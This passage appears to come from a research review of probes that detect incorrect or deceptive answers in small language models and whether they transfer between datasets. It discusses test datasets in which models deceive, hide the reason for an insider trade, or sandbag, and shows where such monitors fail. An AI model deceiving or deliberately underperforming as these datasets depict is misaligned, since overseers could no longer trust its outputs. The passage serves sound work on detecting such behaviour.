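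| Model | Lead within a dataset | Lead on other datasets | Share kept | Transfers that beat guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.9 points | 15.2 points | 81% | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.1 points | −7.0 points | −54% | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 points | −1.2 points | −14% | 3 of 6 |

Two very low scores on PopQA pull down Gemma's average. The probe trained on ConfabQA was 38.3% accurate there and the one trained on TriviaQA 46.8%, while guessing would have scored about 80%. Gemma's other four transfers beat guessing by an average of 8.3 points. Qwen's probes had only a small lead over guessing before transfer.

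A misplaced cut-off could produce scores this low even if the ranking transferred. About 20% of Gemma's PopQA answers were correct. A probe that ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one would still be only 38% accurate if its cut-off classified 77% of the incorrect answers as correct. Kazei kept the source dataset's cut-off and scaling, so accuracy alone can't show whether Gemma's probes learned the wrong direction. AUROC would show this because it measures ranking without using a cut-off.

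The same problem affects Llama's one failure. Its probe from ConfabQA scored 79.8% on PopQA, below the 87.3% from guessing, while its probe from PopQA scored 94.0% on ConfabQA, slightly above ConfabQA's own probe. This asymmetry may be due to a cut-off from ConfabQA that was too lenient for PopQA, where far more of the answers were incorrect.

Refusals could also have helped the Llama probes transfer. About 92% of Llama's incorrect responses on ConfabQA were refusals, and it refused 63% of the PopQA questions, whereas Gemma and Qwen refused very few questions outside ConfabQA. A Llama probe that detected a coming refusal would therefore transfer fairly well. When Kazei removed refusals from PopQA and TriviaQA, the Llama probes kept about 83% of their lead over the text classifiers, so they detect more than refusals within those datasets. But the 81% transfer figure still includes refusals,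 and it measures the lead over guessing, not over the text classifiers.

Kazei suggests that post-training explains Llama's stronger signal. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways. Training two copies of one model, one with that step and one without, would be a better test.

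### Deception probes in five small models

In a 2026 LessWrong post, a researcher tested whether deception probes transfer in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for deception probes in Llama 3.3 70B. The researcher reproduced nine of Apollo's published values from its released scores, then trained new probes on three of Apollo's datasets in three Llama and two Gemma models.

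The labels mark whether a response is deceptive, which is different from whether a statement is false. In the role-play dataset, a model plays characters who may deceive. In the insider-trading dataset, it may hide the reason for a trade. The third dataset concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The 70B model wrote all the responses, and the smaller models only read them. The smaller models' activations can therefore contain only what they represent about the 70B model's text, not their own plan to deceive.

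Within a dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 in every model. Across datasets, the average over 30 tests was 0.468. The lowest scores, between 0.157 and 0.273, came from the five tests of probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging. The probes tended to rank examples in reverse order in all five. The other 25 tests averaged about 0.52, which is close to chance.

The sandbagging dataset probably contains a shortcut. Probes trained and tested on it scored at least 0.99 in every model, including the one with 1 billion parameters. Its responses are multiple-choice answers, whereas the role-play responses are free-form dialogue, so a probe could easily pick up stylistic features that relate to deception differently in the two sets. A classifier given only the wording, like those Garg used, would help test this.

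The researcher doesn't think these results refute Apollo's findings, because the experiment didn't include the 70B model. Using the larger model's responses kept the text the same for every model, but it also means the results may not apply to lies the small models write themselves.

A probe on a small model can transfer perfectly between subjects when the format stays the same. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that separates honest responses from lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored an AUROC of 1.000 in all six transfers between geography, science and history. However, each subject had only 12 facts, and the probe could have relied on any cue that separated honest responses from lies in the same way across subjects, rather than on a signal of deception. The experiment didn't test transfer to another format.

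### Patterns across models

The reversal from role-play to sandbagging appeared in all five models, and Azizian and colleagues found similar matrices in three. A high score on the source dataset was a poor guide to transfer. Gemma's probes had a larger lead within datasets than Qwen's but did worse on other datasets, and the almost perfect sandbagging scores didn't come with good transfer between datasets. Probes transferred poorly to PopQA in both Llama and Gemma, probably in part because the models answered so few of its questions correctly.

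Other results vary with the model. Bao and colleagues found that probes transfer better to negated statements in more capable models, and Ying and colleagues found that they transfer better to sycophantic lies in base models than in chat models. Post-training can therefore change transfer even when model size stays the same.

Model size predicts transfer less reliably than Marks's results for Llama 2 suggested. In the deception tests, scores within the role-play dataset rose from 0.863 in the 1B Llama model to 0.936 in the 8B one, but transfer from role-play to sandbagging didn't improve, with scores of 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157 in the 1B, 3B and 8B models.

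Good transfer for one kind of label doesn't justify using the same model's probes for another. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were far apart on correctness in Kazei's matrix, at 81% and −54%, but close on deception, scoring 0.221 and 0.186 from role-play to sandbagging.
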